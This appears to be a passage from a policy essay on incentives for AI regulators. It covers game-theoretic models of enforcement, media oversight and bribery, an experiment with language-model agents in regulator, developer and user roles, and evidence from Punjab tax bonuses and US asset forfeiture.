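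c_I < p_w × (b_I + c_w)

This is the third inequality that must hold for full cooperation when commentators investigate regulators. In the simulations, p_w was 0.5 and c_w was 1, so investigating at a cost of 0.5 is worthwhile with any positive reputational benefit, while at a cost of 5 it is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds 9. In runs with a high investigation cost and small reputational stakes, commentators stopped investigating and unsafe development increased.

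The model assumes that lazy commentators err half of the time even when every regulator enforces, so the inequality doesn't depend on how many regulators shirk. This doesn't solve the problem of attention, because if every regulator enforced, a real commentator could repeat last year's favourable verdict and be right every time. Investigation would then bring no benefit, and commentators would give it up. For the media to keep investigating, they need to earn something from it when the news is good, perhaps through subscribers who value the checking itself.

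In another version of the model, commentators investigate developers instead of regulators. Users then avoid unsafe products, so developers comply to keep their customers, and regulators save money by not enforcing the rules. Safe development without enforcement is stable if commentators profit from investigating and the income from a sale exceeds the cost of complying. The paper calls this "soft" regulation. Public safety then depends on whether journalists can examine AI systems, and they usually have no legal right to inspect source code or training data.

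In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) left out regulators to see what the media could do alone. They cite cases where coverage changed a company's conduct. For example, after the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. But a lax safety evaluation may leave journalists no evidence as clear as a leaked contract.

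In their model, developers make safe or unsafe products, and users either always adopt them, never adopt them, follow a free outlet that gives random advice, or pay for an outlet that is usually right. In one set of runs, the developer gained 0.4 from each sale, and the user gained 0.4 from a safe product and lost 0.8 from an unsafe one. The paid outlet charged 0.05 and was right 90 per cent of the time.

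Users stop paying because, when every product is safe, following the paid outlet leaves them 0.09 worse off per product than always adopting. The fee accounts for 0.05 of this, and false alarms, which make users miss good products, account for 0.04. Paying for advice is better than always adopting only if more than about 12 per cent of products are unsafe.

An outlet's accuracy also matters to developers. If all users follow an outlet that is right with probability *q*, a developer gains (2*q* − 1) × 0.4 in sales by being safe. When safety costs 0.2, being safe is worthwhile only if *q* is above 75 per cent. A less accurate outlet would turn too many customers away from safe developers and send too many to unsafe ones.

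Markets often went through a cycle in which users followed the paid outlet, developers became safe, users stopped paying and adopted everything, and developers then cut safety until the outlet was worth paying for again. Other markets collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 per cent led to this collapse. In one pair of runs, a market that started with half of its developers safe kept cycling, while one that started at 45 per cent collapsed. Markets with a limited number of actors could recover from a collapse, because the actors sometimes tried new strategies at random.

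### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* defines trust as checking less often. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds, and checking the developer's conduct lowers the user's payoff. Some users adopt or decline without ever checking. Others check every round and stop using a product after it proves unsafe. A trusting user checks every round until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then checks a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, the trusting user does a little less than half as much checking over the ten rounds as a user who checks every round.

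In the main simulations, a safe product was worth 4 to the user, safety cost the developer 0.5, and the punishment for an unsafe product was only 0.1. The punishment alone could not have deterred anyone, so compliance depended on users. When the cost of checking was low, developers moved to full compliance. At a cost of 0.5 per check, compliance rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

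The study also used simulated agents that learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Cooperation held up better among these agents, surviving at a checking cost of 1 but failing at 2. When they experimented more often, 56 per cent of developers still complied at a cost of 2. Experimentation helps because it keeps some checkers in the population even when checking isn't worth its cost. A government could try to get the same effect by funding a consumer group to keep checking. The group's reports would affect regulators' income only if enough users acted on them.

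In this model, universal adoption of safe products is stable if the punishment exceeds the cost of safety, even if no user ever checks. But if the punishment had to come from a regulator whose income depended on users' attention, the regulator would have no reason to impose it if users never checked.

### A regulator with a stake in adoption

A regulator whose income depends on adoption has an interest in promoting AI. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, an enforcing regulator receives b_R even when a user adopts an unsafe product. Users never react to the violations the regulator finds, so it can punish violators without losing income.

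Real users might well react to a published violation. Suppose they abandon the product, and the regulator loses the funding of 4 that their use would have brought. With the model's other values, a regulator that checked and kept quiet would earn 3.5, while one that punished the developer publicly would earn −1 plus the catch reward. It would gain from publishing only if the reward exceeded 4.5. Under this kind of funding, a regulator may need a catch reward to make publishing violations worthwhile, which is a different use of the reward from getting enforcement started.

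One reply is that promotion without enforcement leaves the regulator worse off if users find out. Suppose the regulator would lose its net income of 3.5 from each of the next 100 products if one hidden violation were exposed. Without a catch reward, it gains 4.5 by hiding the violation, so a 1.3 per cent chance of exposure is enough to make honesty the better choice. The objection is therefore most serious where outsiders are unlikely to discover a cover-up, or where the regulator expects the industry to have moved on before they do.

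Another reply is that the regulator's income need not rise with sales. The stability condition requires only that a regulator loses its funding if it shirks. A government could collect a fixed levy from developers and withhold a regulator's share if back-checks show it was not enforcing the rules. That would remove the regulator's interest in sales, though it would again require a second monitor. Public agencies funded by fees from the industries they oversee already face this tension.

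### Language models in the three roles

Researchers have not yet tested conditional trust on real AI regulators, but *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* tested it with language models. Three AI agents played a regulator, a developer and a user, with the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' model. In each game, all three ran on the same language model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and they could not communicate. The experiment varied the catch reward and set the checking cost at 0.5 or 5. Unsafe AI either harmed users slightly (ε = −0.1) or gave them a fifth of the benefit of safe AI (ε = 0.2).

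The table summarises the games that lasted a single round.

| Model | Without conditional trust | With conditional trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | users mostly declined; regulators enforced more often as the reward rose | more trust, compliance and enforcement at both checking costs |
| Mistral Large | similar to GPT-4o when checking was cheap; full cooperation prevailed when it was expensive | users declined, developers violated and regulators shirked |

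Larger rewards often led the regulator agents to enforce more, but conditional trust helped with one model and hurt with the other. The GPT-4o result also often changed when the experimenters gave one agent a personality, such as making the regulator strict or the user cautious. They did this in a repeat of the game where checking reduced payoffs only slightly and unsafe AI was harmful. In most of these games, GPT-4o also moved to distrust, violations and shirking.

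The results differed in ten-round games. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated often at first and less as the game went on, while users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. A larger reward raised enforcement in the Mistral games when the cost of checking was low, but regulators became more lenient when it was high and the other agents were already behaving well. This fits the theory of the catch reward. The paper is inconsistent about repeated play under conditional trust. Its results section describes cooperation with Mistral Large, while its discussion describes a lack of trust with both models.

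*Media and responsible AI governance* used the same two models in a four-player game that included a commentator. The regulator agents mostly did not enforce the rules, even in the version where commentators investigated regulators and the theory predicts enforcement. The wording of the prompt may have contributed. In the printed example, the description of the regulator's role mentions leniency before strictness, but the payoffs make Option A the strict choice. The prompt never labels the options as strict or lenient, so an agent that assumed they followed the order of the description would have chosen the opposite of what it intended.

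Both models are long superseded, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the regulator game with newer ones. Later studies, including *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), have used the same testing software for other games. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which reviews this work, notes a finding that the wording of a game could affect behaviour as much as the choice of model. Results from newer models would still be weak evidence about agencies, because a language model playing a regulator has no budget to lose and no staff to pay, and its choices may reflect what people have written about regulators as much as the payoffs in the prompt.

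## When the regulated company can outbid the reward

In the models of passivity, a regulator that finds a violation always punishes the developer. A real regulator could instead take a bribe from the developer to keep quiet.

Suppose that a regulator in the model of Alalawi and colleagues has caught a violator. If it reports the violation, the developer loses the punishment, *u*, and the regulator gains the net reward, *r*, which is the catch reward minus the cost of punishing (b_fo − *v*). If the developer pays the regulator an amount *b* to keep quiet, the developer loses *b* and the regulator gains *b*. Both do better with silence if:

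*r* < *b* < *u*

Such a bribe exists whenever the punishment is larger than the net reward. The simulations used 1.5 for both, so neither side could have gained from a bribe. The equal values are probably a coincidence, because the model has no side payments. If the government doubled the punishment to 3 to save on inspections, the company and the regulator would together gain 1.5 from silence. How they split it depends on their bargaining power. Søreide and Rose-Ackerman (2017) note that an official can usually take a larger share when the decision matters more to the client.

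Bribery weakens deterrence because violators pay a bribe instead of a larger fine. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) gives an example with a fine of $10,000 and an 11 per cent chance of catching an offender. If enforcers are honest, the law deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. If enforcers take bribes of $7,000 from offenders and extort the same sum from some innocent people, the law deters only those who would gain less than $539. A larger fine would raise the bribe and restore some deterrence, but an unsafe AI product would still stay on sale whenever the company paid the bribe.

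### Bribes as a reason to inspect

A regulator that can take bribes to ignore violations has more reason to look for them. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modeled this effect with a factory and a pollution inspector. The inspector receives a reward for reporting pollution and risks a penalty for taking a bribe. The factory decides how much to pollute while the inspector decides how hard to look, and they negotiate a bribe if the inspector finds something. Mookherjee and Png found that a heavier penalty for corruption can increase pollution.

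The inspection game shows how this can happen. In the table, the punishment is 3, checking and complying each cost 0.5, all users trust, and the regulator and developer split any gain from silence equally. The second column gives the combined penalty the two expect for bribery, allowing for the chance of discovery.

| Net reward | Expected penalties for bribery | Regulator's gain per violator found | Violating share | Enforcing share |
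|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 (bribe) | 22% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.75 (bribe, less its expected penalty) | 29% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 (reward) | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 (reward) | 17% | 17% |

As the expected penalties rise, finding a violator becomes less profitable for the regulator, so checking is worthwhile only if developers violate more often. Expected penalties of 1.5 eliminate bribery but leave a third of developers violating, up from 22 per cent. The last row does better on both counts because the regulator now checks to earn the reward instead of a bribe. Mookherjee and Png similarly concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and that society should eliminate it.

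A slightly larger reward may only raise the bribe. If the net reward in the first row rises from 1.5 to 2, the bribe rises from 2.25 to 2.5 and the regulator still reports nothing. The increase has to be large enough to make reporting the better option. Bribes also rose in an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that paid tax inspectors by results.

### False accusations and extortion

A reward larger than the punishment creates the opposite problem. If the net reward is 2 and the punishment is 1.5, a regulator and a compliant developer could profit by inventing a violation together. After the regulator compensated the developer for the punishment, they would have 0.5 to share at the government's expense.

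A regulator can also abuse its power without the developer's consent. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish between framing, or reporting an innocent person to collect the reward, and extortion, or threatening to do so unless the person pays. Both weaken deterrence because people who comply may still lose money. If violators expect to lose $1,000 and innocent people expect to lose $200, breaking the rule costs only $800 more than following it.

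Enforcers can profit from framing people even when the reward is well below the fine. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the state detects 6 per cent of framing and fines the enforcer $10,000 for it, so framing is profitable at any reward above $638. Stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000, even though the state detects a tenth of bribes and fines both sides $10,000. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that the government should set the reward at $638 and tolerate bribery. If enforcers have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600, which stops bribery but allows extortion.

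They conclude that the state should not punish extortion, because an enforcer who can no longer extort money will frame the victim instead. They acknowledge that this may not hold if framing takes effort, or if some enforcers who threaten to frame someone would never do it.

An evaluator might be able to frame an AI developer without forging evidence, because whoever chooses the test prompts and the pass mark can probably make almost any large model fail something. Even a weak accusation could delay a launch. Publishing the pass mark in advance and letting a second laboratory repeat the test would make a false accusation easier to expose. The government could then offer a larger reward without encouraging as much framing.

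### A percentage fine against an official's bonus

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion faces a fine of $600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover, the ceiling in EU law for providers of general-purpose AI models. The official who found the violation earns $200,000 a year, so a reward that matched the fine would equal 3,000 years of her salary. Even if she were promised a bonus of 1 per cent of the fine, or $6 million, the developer could offer her $10 million to overlook the violation and still save $590 million.

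Penalties for bribery reduce the reward that the government needs. By Polinsky and Shavell's condition, both sides gain from a bribe if:

chance of discovery × (developer's penalty + official's penalty) < fine − reward

Suppose the state discovers one bribe in ten. When it does, the developer pays the original $600 million and the official loses everything she owns, worth $1 million. The expected penalties total about $60 million, so the reward would still have to be about $540 million.

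The condition depends on the sum of the penalties, regardless of who pays them. The government can therefore impose most of the penalty on the developer, which has far more to lose than the official. If a developer caught bribing an official had to pay 10 per cent of its turnover, or $2 billion, a 30 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to stop bribery without any reward.

### A post worth keeping

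Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that an enforcer caught taking a bribe would lose something valuable. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, derives the size of this premium. Let *w* be the official's pay, *d* the pay she could get elsewhere, *b* the bribe and *p* the chance that the state catches her and dismisses her. If she refuses the bribe, she receives *w*. If she accepts it, she receives *d* with probability *p*, and *w* + *b* otherwise. The two options are equal when:

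*w* − *d* = *b* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If an official has a 10 per cent chance of being dismissed for taking a $5 million bribe, the pay premium has to be worth $45 million to make them refuse it. At a 50 per cent chance, it has to be worth only $5 million. Over ten years in the post, those premiums come to $4.5 million and $500,000 a year, both far above an ordinary public salary. Better detection therefore deters bribery much more than a moderate pay rise does.

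The government could recover the premium by charging officials an entry fee, as Becker and Stigler suggested. Olken objects that a government holding large fees would be tempted to dismiss officials without cause. A fee or deposit may be more practical for a licensed private regulator, because a firm can put up more money than an official. Becker and Stigler also considered letting enforcers keep the fines they win. The reward would then equal the punishment, so there would be nothing to gain from a bribe. An enforcer who lost a case would have to pay the defendant's legal costs, which would discourage weak accusations.

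The premium is measured against outside pay, which is a particular problem in AI. If developers would pay our official $600,000, losing a post that pays $200,000 is no punishment, unless a dismissal for corruption also makes her unemployable in the industry. To offer any premium, the government would have to pay her more than $600,000.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), as summarised by Olken, examined what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15 per cent while monitoring was most intense, and were still about 10 per cent below their original level after it eased. Higher pay for purchasing officers made a significant difference only in that second phase, when an extra 10 per cent in pay, relative to what an officer could earn elsewhere, was associated with a further price drop of about 2.5 per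 cent. This fits the theory that higher pay has no effect without monitoring and adds little when monitoring alone deters theft.

Olken's own experiment on village road projects in Indonesia shows that audits can find problems without leading to punishment. He raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, to 19 per cent. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural lapses that could not prove theft. Project leaders also became more likely to hire their relatives, which the auditors did not check. The probability *p* in the formula is therefore the chance of punishment. Officials can also shift to forms of payment that inspectors do not check.

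### Hidden evidence and lower stakes

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991) models an agency that can hide evidence to help the company it regulates. Congress pays the company, a monopoly, to supply a good but does not know whether its costs are low or high. A low-cost company can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference as extra profit. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true cost. It can hide that proof by reporting that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence.

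Proof of high costs doesn't hurt the company, because it earns no extra profit in that case anyway. Proof of low costs would eliminate the extra profit, so the company is willing to pay up to that amount to hide it. Favours lose value on the way to the agency, for example because they have to be discreet. If the company spends 1 + *t* to give the agency a benefit worth 1, honest reporting requires:

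reward for reporting ≥ company's gain from hidden evidence / (1 + *t*)

With $600 million at stake, the reward has to be $300 million if the company must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit, or $60 million if it must spend $10. Restrictions on gifts and future jobs therefore reduce the reward needed if they make these favours more expensive for the company.

Because rewards cost public money, Laffont and Tirole's Congress also reduces the amount at stake. It gives a company that claims to have high costs a contract with weaker incentives to save money, so a low-cost company profits less from pretending to have high costs. That makes bribery cheaper to prevent but production less efficient. A government setting fines for AI developers faces a similar choice. In the inspection game, it could halve the punishment and double the share of regulators that enforce, which would deter developers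 equally well and make a regulator's silence worth less to them. It could also approve a model in stages, so that no single evaluation decides whether the whole product is approved.

A group's influence over the agency depends on more than how much it is willing to pay. Laffont and Tirole found that groups have more power when they benefit from keeping Congress uninformed. Developers that want to hide a dangerous test result benefit in this way, while users who want the result published have nothing to gain by paying the agency to hide it.

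Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress aims to serve the public, and they call this an oversimplification. A company can also influence an agency through elected officials, for instance by funding their campaigns.

### More people to silence

Several independent checkers are harder to bribe than one. Suppose the developer facing the $600 million fine has to bribe four checkers, and each bribe has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others. The chance that at least one is discovered is 34 per cent. If the penalty for bribery is $2 billion, the developer would expect to lose about $690 million, which is more than the fine.

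This works only if the checkers are independent, and they may not be if they rely on the same developers for business. Corrupt colleagues also have reason to protect one another. Olken gives an example in which the chance of detection equals the share of honest officials. If the pay premium is worth as much as the bribe, an official stays honest only when more than half of her colleagues are honest. A brief crackdown that pushes the honest share above half could therefore have a lasting effect.

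Rewards for whistleblowers extend the same idea to the developer's staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. At 10 per cent, an employee who reported a violation that led to a $600 million fine would receive $60 million. If ten employees knew about the violation and each could claim the reward by reporting first, buying their silence would cost the developer as much as the fine.

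Such a scheme can act as a check on regulators if employees report to a court or a separate agency. The reward could also cover evidence that an official concealed a violation, which would give the regulator's own staff a reason to come forward. But whistleblowers can make false accusations too, and they can report only what somebody has noticed, so there may be nothing to report if neither the developer nor its regulator tested a model for a dangerous capability.

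### Later jobs as deferred payment

Laffont and Tirole thought monetary bribes were uncommon and the hope of a future job in industry was a more pervasive influence. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that economists often treat bribes and future jobs as substitutes. A job that pays $500,000 a year more than a government post is worth an extra $5 million over ten years, before discounting. A developer that offers a job instead of a bribe pays only after the favour, often legally, and may never have to make an explicit promise. But the official has to trust that the offer will come, so it is worth less to her than the same amount in cash.

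The prospect of a future job could make officials either more lenient or stricter. Under the "rent-seeking" hypothesis, they go easy on companies to please future employers or to build a network they can sell. The "human capital" hypothesis is that officials enforce strictly to develop and show their skill, because employers want people who understand the rules.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, compared the two. Their study, published in a journal in 2015, covered 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms and 58 per cent were still at the SEC when data collection ended. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged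 the company's chief executive.

Lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages in cases where damages were awarded, but did not differ on the other two measures. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28 per cent higher damages than those who joined a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

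This mostly supports the human capital hypothesis. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who went to these specialist firms if they had been based in Washington, with easier access to senior officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. Ability could also explain the main result, since more able lawyers might both win tougher outcomes and attract better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, and it did not change.

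A more serious limitation is that the study covers only what happens after the SEC files charges. An official who wants to please a company could drop the investigation before then, and the SEC does not publish data on companies it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) adds that former staff routinely help companies influence SEC rules and win exemptions from federal law, neither of which would appear in court outcomes. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

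AI evaluators differ from these lawyers in ways that could favour either hypothesis. Developers' safety teams need people who can find dangerous behaviour in a model, so publishing a thorough evaluation could help an evaluator get hired. But only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so an evaluator who antagonises one of them loses a large share of potential employers. Leniency is also easiest when deciding which models to examine and which early warning signs to pursue, and comparable decisions at the SEC could not be observed in the study.

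Governments can restrict such moves. A former head of SEC enforcement could not appear before the agency for his new firm's clients for one year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. deHaan and colleagues warn that banning such moves altogether would probably force the SEC to pay more or make it harder to recruit the best lawyers. An AI agency that already struggles to match developers' salaries would have the same problem.

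Agencies can reward enforcement with promotion. Kalmenovitz (2020) studied all SEC enforcement attorneys from 2002 to 2017 and found that those with heavier enforcement caseloads were promoted faster and more often. The prospect of promotion gives officials a reason not to be lenient, but for an AI specialist the pay rise may be small compared with what a developer could offer.

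## What happened when public enforcers were paid by results

No experiment has varied the pay of an AI regulator. But governments have given tax collectors a share of the revenue, let police forces keep the property they seize, and charged drug companies to review their products. Most of these enforcers had plenty of violations to find, so the cases are better evidence of whether rewards get enforcement started than of whether they keep it going once people comply.

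### A share of the tax in Punjab

The clearest test took place in Punjab, Pakistan. Inspectors there calculate each owner's property tax from a formula, but they can still do favours. A rented home is taxed ten times as much as an owner-occupied one, so an inspector who records a tenant as the owner cuts the tax by 90 per cent. On average, official valuations were 19 per cent lower than those from an independent survey of a sample of properties. Owners estimated that the usual yearly bribe for a property like theirs was about half of what they paid in tax.

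*Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports a two-year test of three kinds of bonus, run with the provincial government. Public lotteries assigned 218 of the province's 482 tax districts to a scheme, and the rest served as the comparison group. A team of three officials collects the tax in each district. Under the "revenue" scheme, the team received 20 to 40 per cent of what it collected above a benchmark based on the district's past revenue. The "revenue plus" scheme used the same formula, then added or subtracted about three quarters of a salary depending on how taxpayers rated the service and how accurate the valuations were. Under the "flexible bonus", a committee of senior officials ranked the teams on a wider set of criteria. The bonuses at least doubled many officials' pay.

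Over the two years, revenue grew by about 41 per cent in the districts with a bonus and by about 28 per cent in the comparison districts. The table compares the schemes at the end of the second year. The government's return is the extra revenue minus the bonuses, as a percentage of the bonuses.

| Scheme | Total revenue, against comparison districts | Current-year taxes only | Government's return |
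|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +14% | +16% | 35 to 51% |
| Revenue plus | +10% | +8% | 14 to 28% |
| Flexible bonus | +6% (could be chance) | +4% (could be chance) | −14 to 0% |

Inspectors earned similar amounts under all three schemes, so extra income alone does not explain the pattern. Another 70 districts got the same progress reports and meetings as districts in the revenue scheme but no money, and their total revenue did not rise significantly. Both results fit the prediction that a flat grant does little and that officials respond to what they would gain from collecting one more rupee. The ranking of the schemes is less certain, because the differences in total revenue could be due to chance and the evidence for differences in current-year taxes is only somewhat stronger.

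In Punjab, the pure revenue scheme did no measurable harm to accuracy or courtesy, although the multitask argument implies that officials on a revenue bonus will neglect both. Revenue plus did slightly better on satisfaction but collected less, and taxpayers rated the service lower under the flexible bonus than in the comparison group. Khan and colleagues suggest that collectors were restrained by fear that influential owners could get them transferred. Large AI developers have influence too, but a regulator's fear of them would more likely weaken enforcement than improve its quality.

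### Higher bribes for most, higher taxes for a few

Bribes rose as well. Owners in districts with a bonus said that people paid bribes more often, and the usual bribe they reported for a property like theirs was 594 rupees (about $6) a year, or 32 per cent, higher than in districts without one. The estimate of the amount is imprecise, but the theory of collusion predicts a rise.

In the model that Khan and colleagues use, an inspector and an owner can agree to report no tax due and share the saving. Cheating has a cost for each of them, such as the risk of punishment or a bad conscience. With every term measured per rupee of evaded tax, they stop colluding when:

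bonus rate + owner's cost of cheating + inspector's cost of cheating > 1

The earlier condition for bribery also applies to tax. Suppose that two owners each owe 100 and have the same bargaining power as the inspector. Cheating costs each side 10 in the first owner's case and 40 in the second's. Without a bonus, both owners pay a bribe of 50 and no tax. With a bonus of 30 per cent on the tax collected, the inspector and the first owner still gain from colluding, but the bribe rises to 65 because the inspector gives up the bonus. The second owner now pays the full 100 in tax and no bribe.

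The owners of most properties in the bonus districts paid no more tax, but they reported higher bribes in the survey. A small number of properties were added to the tax register for the first time or revalued. Their owners paid much more tax but did not report higher bribes, and the new valuations were accurate on average.

The extra bribes may have been larger than the extra tax. Based on the survey figures, the average tax per property rose by about 346 rupees, less than the reported rise in the going bribe. The comparison is rough because not every owner pays a bribe, and the survey question did not make clear whether the answer should allow for that. Khan and colleagues treat bribes as a transfer from owner to inspector, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. That assumption would not hold for AI safety, where a bribe would keep an unsafe product on the market.

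### Inspectors who already knew

The bonus districts each added or revalued about 83 more properties than comparison districts, an increase of 86 per cent. Most of the extra properties were new to the register, but more than half of the newly registered properties had been built before the trial. Inspectors did not report working longer hours, and they spent more time in the office and less in the field. Khan and colleagues infer that inspectors had already known about many of these properties and had been using that knowledge to collect bribes.

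In terms of the earlier models, checking therefore cost almost nothing, and the bonus only had to make disclosure more profitable than silence. An AI regulator has to pay for an evaluation before it learns whether there is anything to report, so a bonus that worked in Punjab might not lead it to run any evaluations.

Punjab was also far from full compliance, so the trial could not show what inspectors would do once they had few evaders left to find. The only hint is in collections of old unpaid taxes, which were about 16 per cent higher than in comparison districts in the first year but showed a smaller gain in the second that could have been chance. Inspectors may have run out of easy cases, though new and altered buildings, at 3 to 4 per cent of properties a year, continually add untaxed value. Khan and colleagues suggest using strong bonuses for short periods when the government most needs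 information, such as during a general revaluation. For AI, that might be the first year of a new rule, when a regulator has to find out which systems it covers.

Results were also unusually easy to measure. Taxpayers paid into designated bank branches, so the researchers could check reported revenue against receipts. Appeals came to at most 1.5 per cent of annual revenue, but an AI developer facing a $600 million fine would appeal. Paying the regulator's bonus when it issued the fine would give it a reason to bring weak cases, while if the bonus came only after the last appeal, the official who did the work might have left.

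### Police forces that keep what they seize

American police forces have received a catch reward for decades through civil asset forfeiture. Police take cash or property they suspect is linked to crime, and the government then brings a case against the property itself. The owner can lose it without being convicted. According to the Institute for Justice (2021), a campaign group, critics say this leads police to pursue revenue instead of justice, while police reply that the proceeds help them fight more crime.

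In most states the police keep all the money from the property they seize, while in a few, such as Maine, it goes to the state's general fund. Since 1984, local forces have also been able to pass seizures through the federal Department of Justice, which returns up to 80 per cent of the proceeds.

When a reward goes to an agency, whoever funds the agency can offset it by cutting the agency's budget. Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, compared police seizures with the amounts that American counties gave their police the following year. Each dollar seized through the federal programme was associated with a cut of $0.95 to $1.55, though the lower estimates are statistically weak. For each dollar seized under state law, the estimated cut was $0.26 to $0.42, but the true figure could be zero. Counties in deficit took back more. Counties moved most of the money from federal seizures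 to courts and prisons, and in hard times some of it to welfare.

The causation could also run the other way, with police seizing more because they expected a budget cut. Baicker and Jacobson tested this using mayoral elections, which raise police budgets for reasons unrelated to seizures. An extra dollar of police spending reduced federal seizures by only about 6 cents, so seizing more to offset expected cuts explains little of the pattern in the federal programme.

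Police forces seemed to notice whether they actually kept the money. The next table uses Baicker and Jacobson's estimates to show what was associated with a state law that let police keep 10 percentage points more of their seizures.

| | Counties take back little | Counties take back a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures under state law, per resident | +28 cents | +19 cents |
| Drug arrests per 100,000 residents | +17 | almost no change |
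| Arrests for serious crimes per 100,000 residents | +14 | −13 |

The averages were 446 drug arrests and 916 arrests for serious crimes such as murder, robbery and burglary. These comparisons are weaker than those in Punjab because the laws did not change during the years studied. The estimates therefore compare different states, which may also differ in how much crime they have or how much priority they give drug crime.

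A government that let an AI regulator keep its fines could likewise cancel the reward by cutting the regulator's ordinary budget, and a law against such cuts may not help. Michigan's law says forfeiture proceeds should not replace ordinary police funding, but Baicker and Jacobson consider such provisions clearly unenforceable.

### More effort, or effort in other places

The arrest figures don't show whether rewards make police work harder or shift their work towards offences that bring in money. In counties that took back little of the money, arrests for both drugs and serious crimes were higher, which does not look like a simple shift. But there are signs of a shift within drug policing. Under more generous state laws, a larger share of drug arrests were for selling in counties that took the money back, but the share was hardly larger where police kept it. Buyers carry cash, which is easy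 to keep. Baicker and Jacobson cite a report that New York police in the 1980s had orders to set up roadblocks on the side of a motorway where buyers arrived with money, instead of the side where sellers carried drugs.

Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019) explain in *To Serve and Collect* why rewards affect the policing of some offences more than others. Victims report burglaries, so the public can judge the police by the share they solve. Most drug use goes unreported, so the number of recorded offences depends on how hard the police look, and they can choose whom to look at. Rewards have more influence where the police have that choice.

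Their study covers 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. Because states with different forfeiture laws also differ in other ways, the researchers did not simply compare their arrests. They tested whether local budget deficits had a different effect on arrests where police could keep at least half of what they seized. The effect differed for drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people but not of white people. Drunk driving arrests followed the same pattern, while for prostitution arrests the effect differed in all three groups.

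Makowsky and colleagues' coefficients suggest that in states where police could not keep what they seized, a deficit larger by 10 per cent of local spending went with about 12 per cent fewer drug arrests of Black people. Where police could keep it, the same increase in the deficit went with almost no change in those arrests. Tight budgets may reduce policing in general, with the prospect of revenue protecting the kinds that bring in money. That still distorts what the police do, but it differs slightly from the paper's description, which is that arrests rise with deficits in states where police keep the proceeds.

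The racial difference may arise because some arrests are easier to make than others. Street dealing is easier to observe than sales among friends in private homes, and some neighbourhoods have less political power to object. A police force seeking revenue will go where arrests are easy and resistance is weak, even if its officers have no prejudice. Makowsky and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their method is less able to identify prejudice. An AI regulator that kept a share of fines would be similarly tempted to pursue small developers that cannot afford a long court case and to leave the largest laboratories alone.

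Pressure to raise money may interfere with other police work, such as criminal investigation. Goldstein, Sances and You (2020), in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, found that police solved violent crimes at significantly lower rates in cities that relied more on fees for their revenue. These cities may differ in other ways too, but the finding held under several statistical methods.

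For an AI regulator, the equivalent of an easy drug arrest would be a missing document or a late report. The regulator can prove such a breach quickly, and the developer would struggle to dispute it. Proving that a developer failed to find a dangerous capability would take months of testing, and the developer's experts would contest the result. A catch reward that paid the same rate for every violation would therefore lead regulators to spend more of their effort on paperwork, much as a subsidy that paid the same rate for every audit would.

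The number of penalties would not show which of these was happening. *Policing for Profit* models towns that receive a larger share of traffic fines. Officers may then enforce more and people may drive more safely. Because each hour of patrol finds fewer offences, the number of tickets could rise or fall. The number of penalties is ambiguous in the inspection game too. If an AI regulator reports two violations one year and none the next, it may have deterred everyone or stopped looking.

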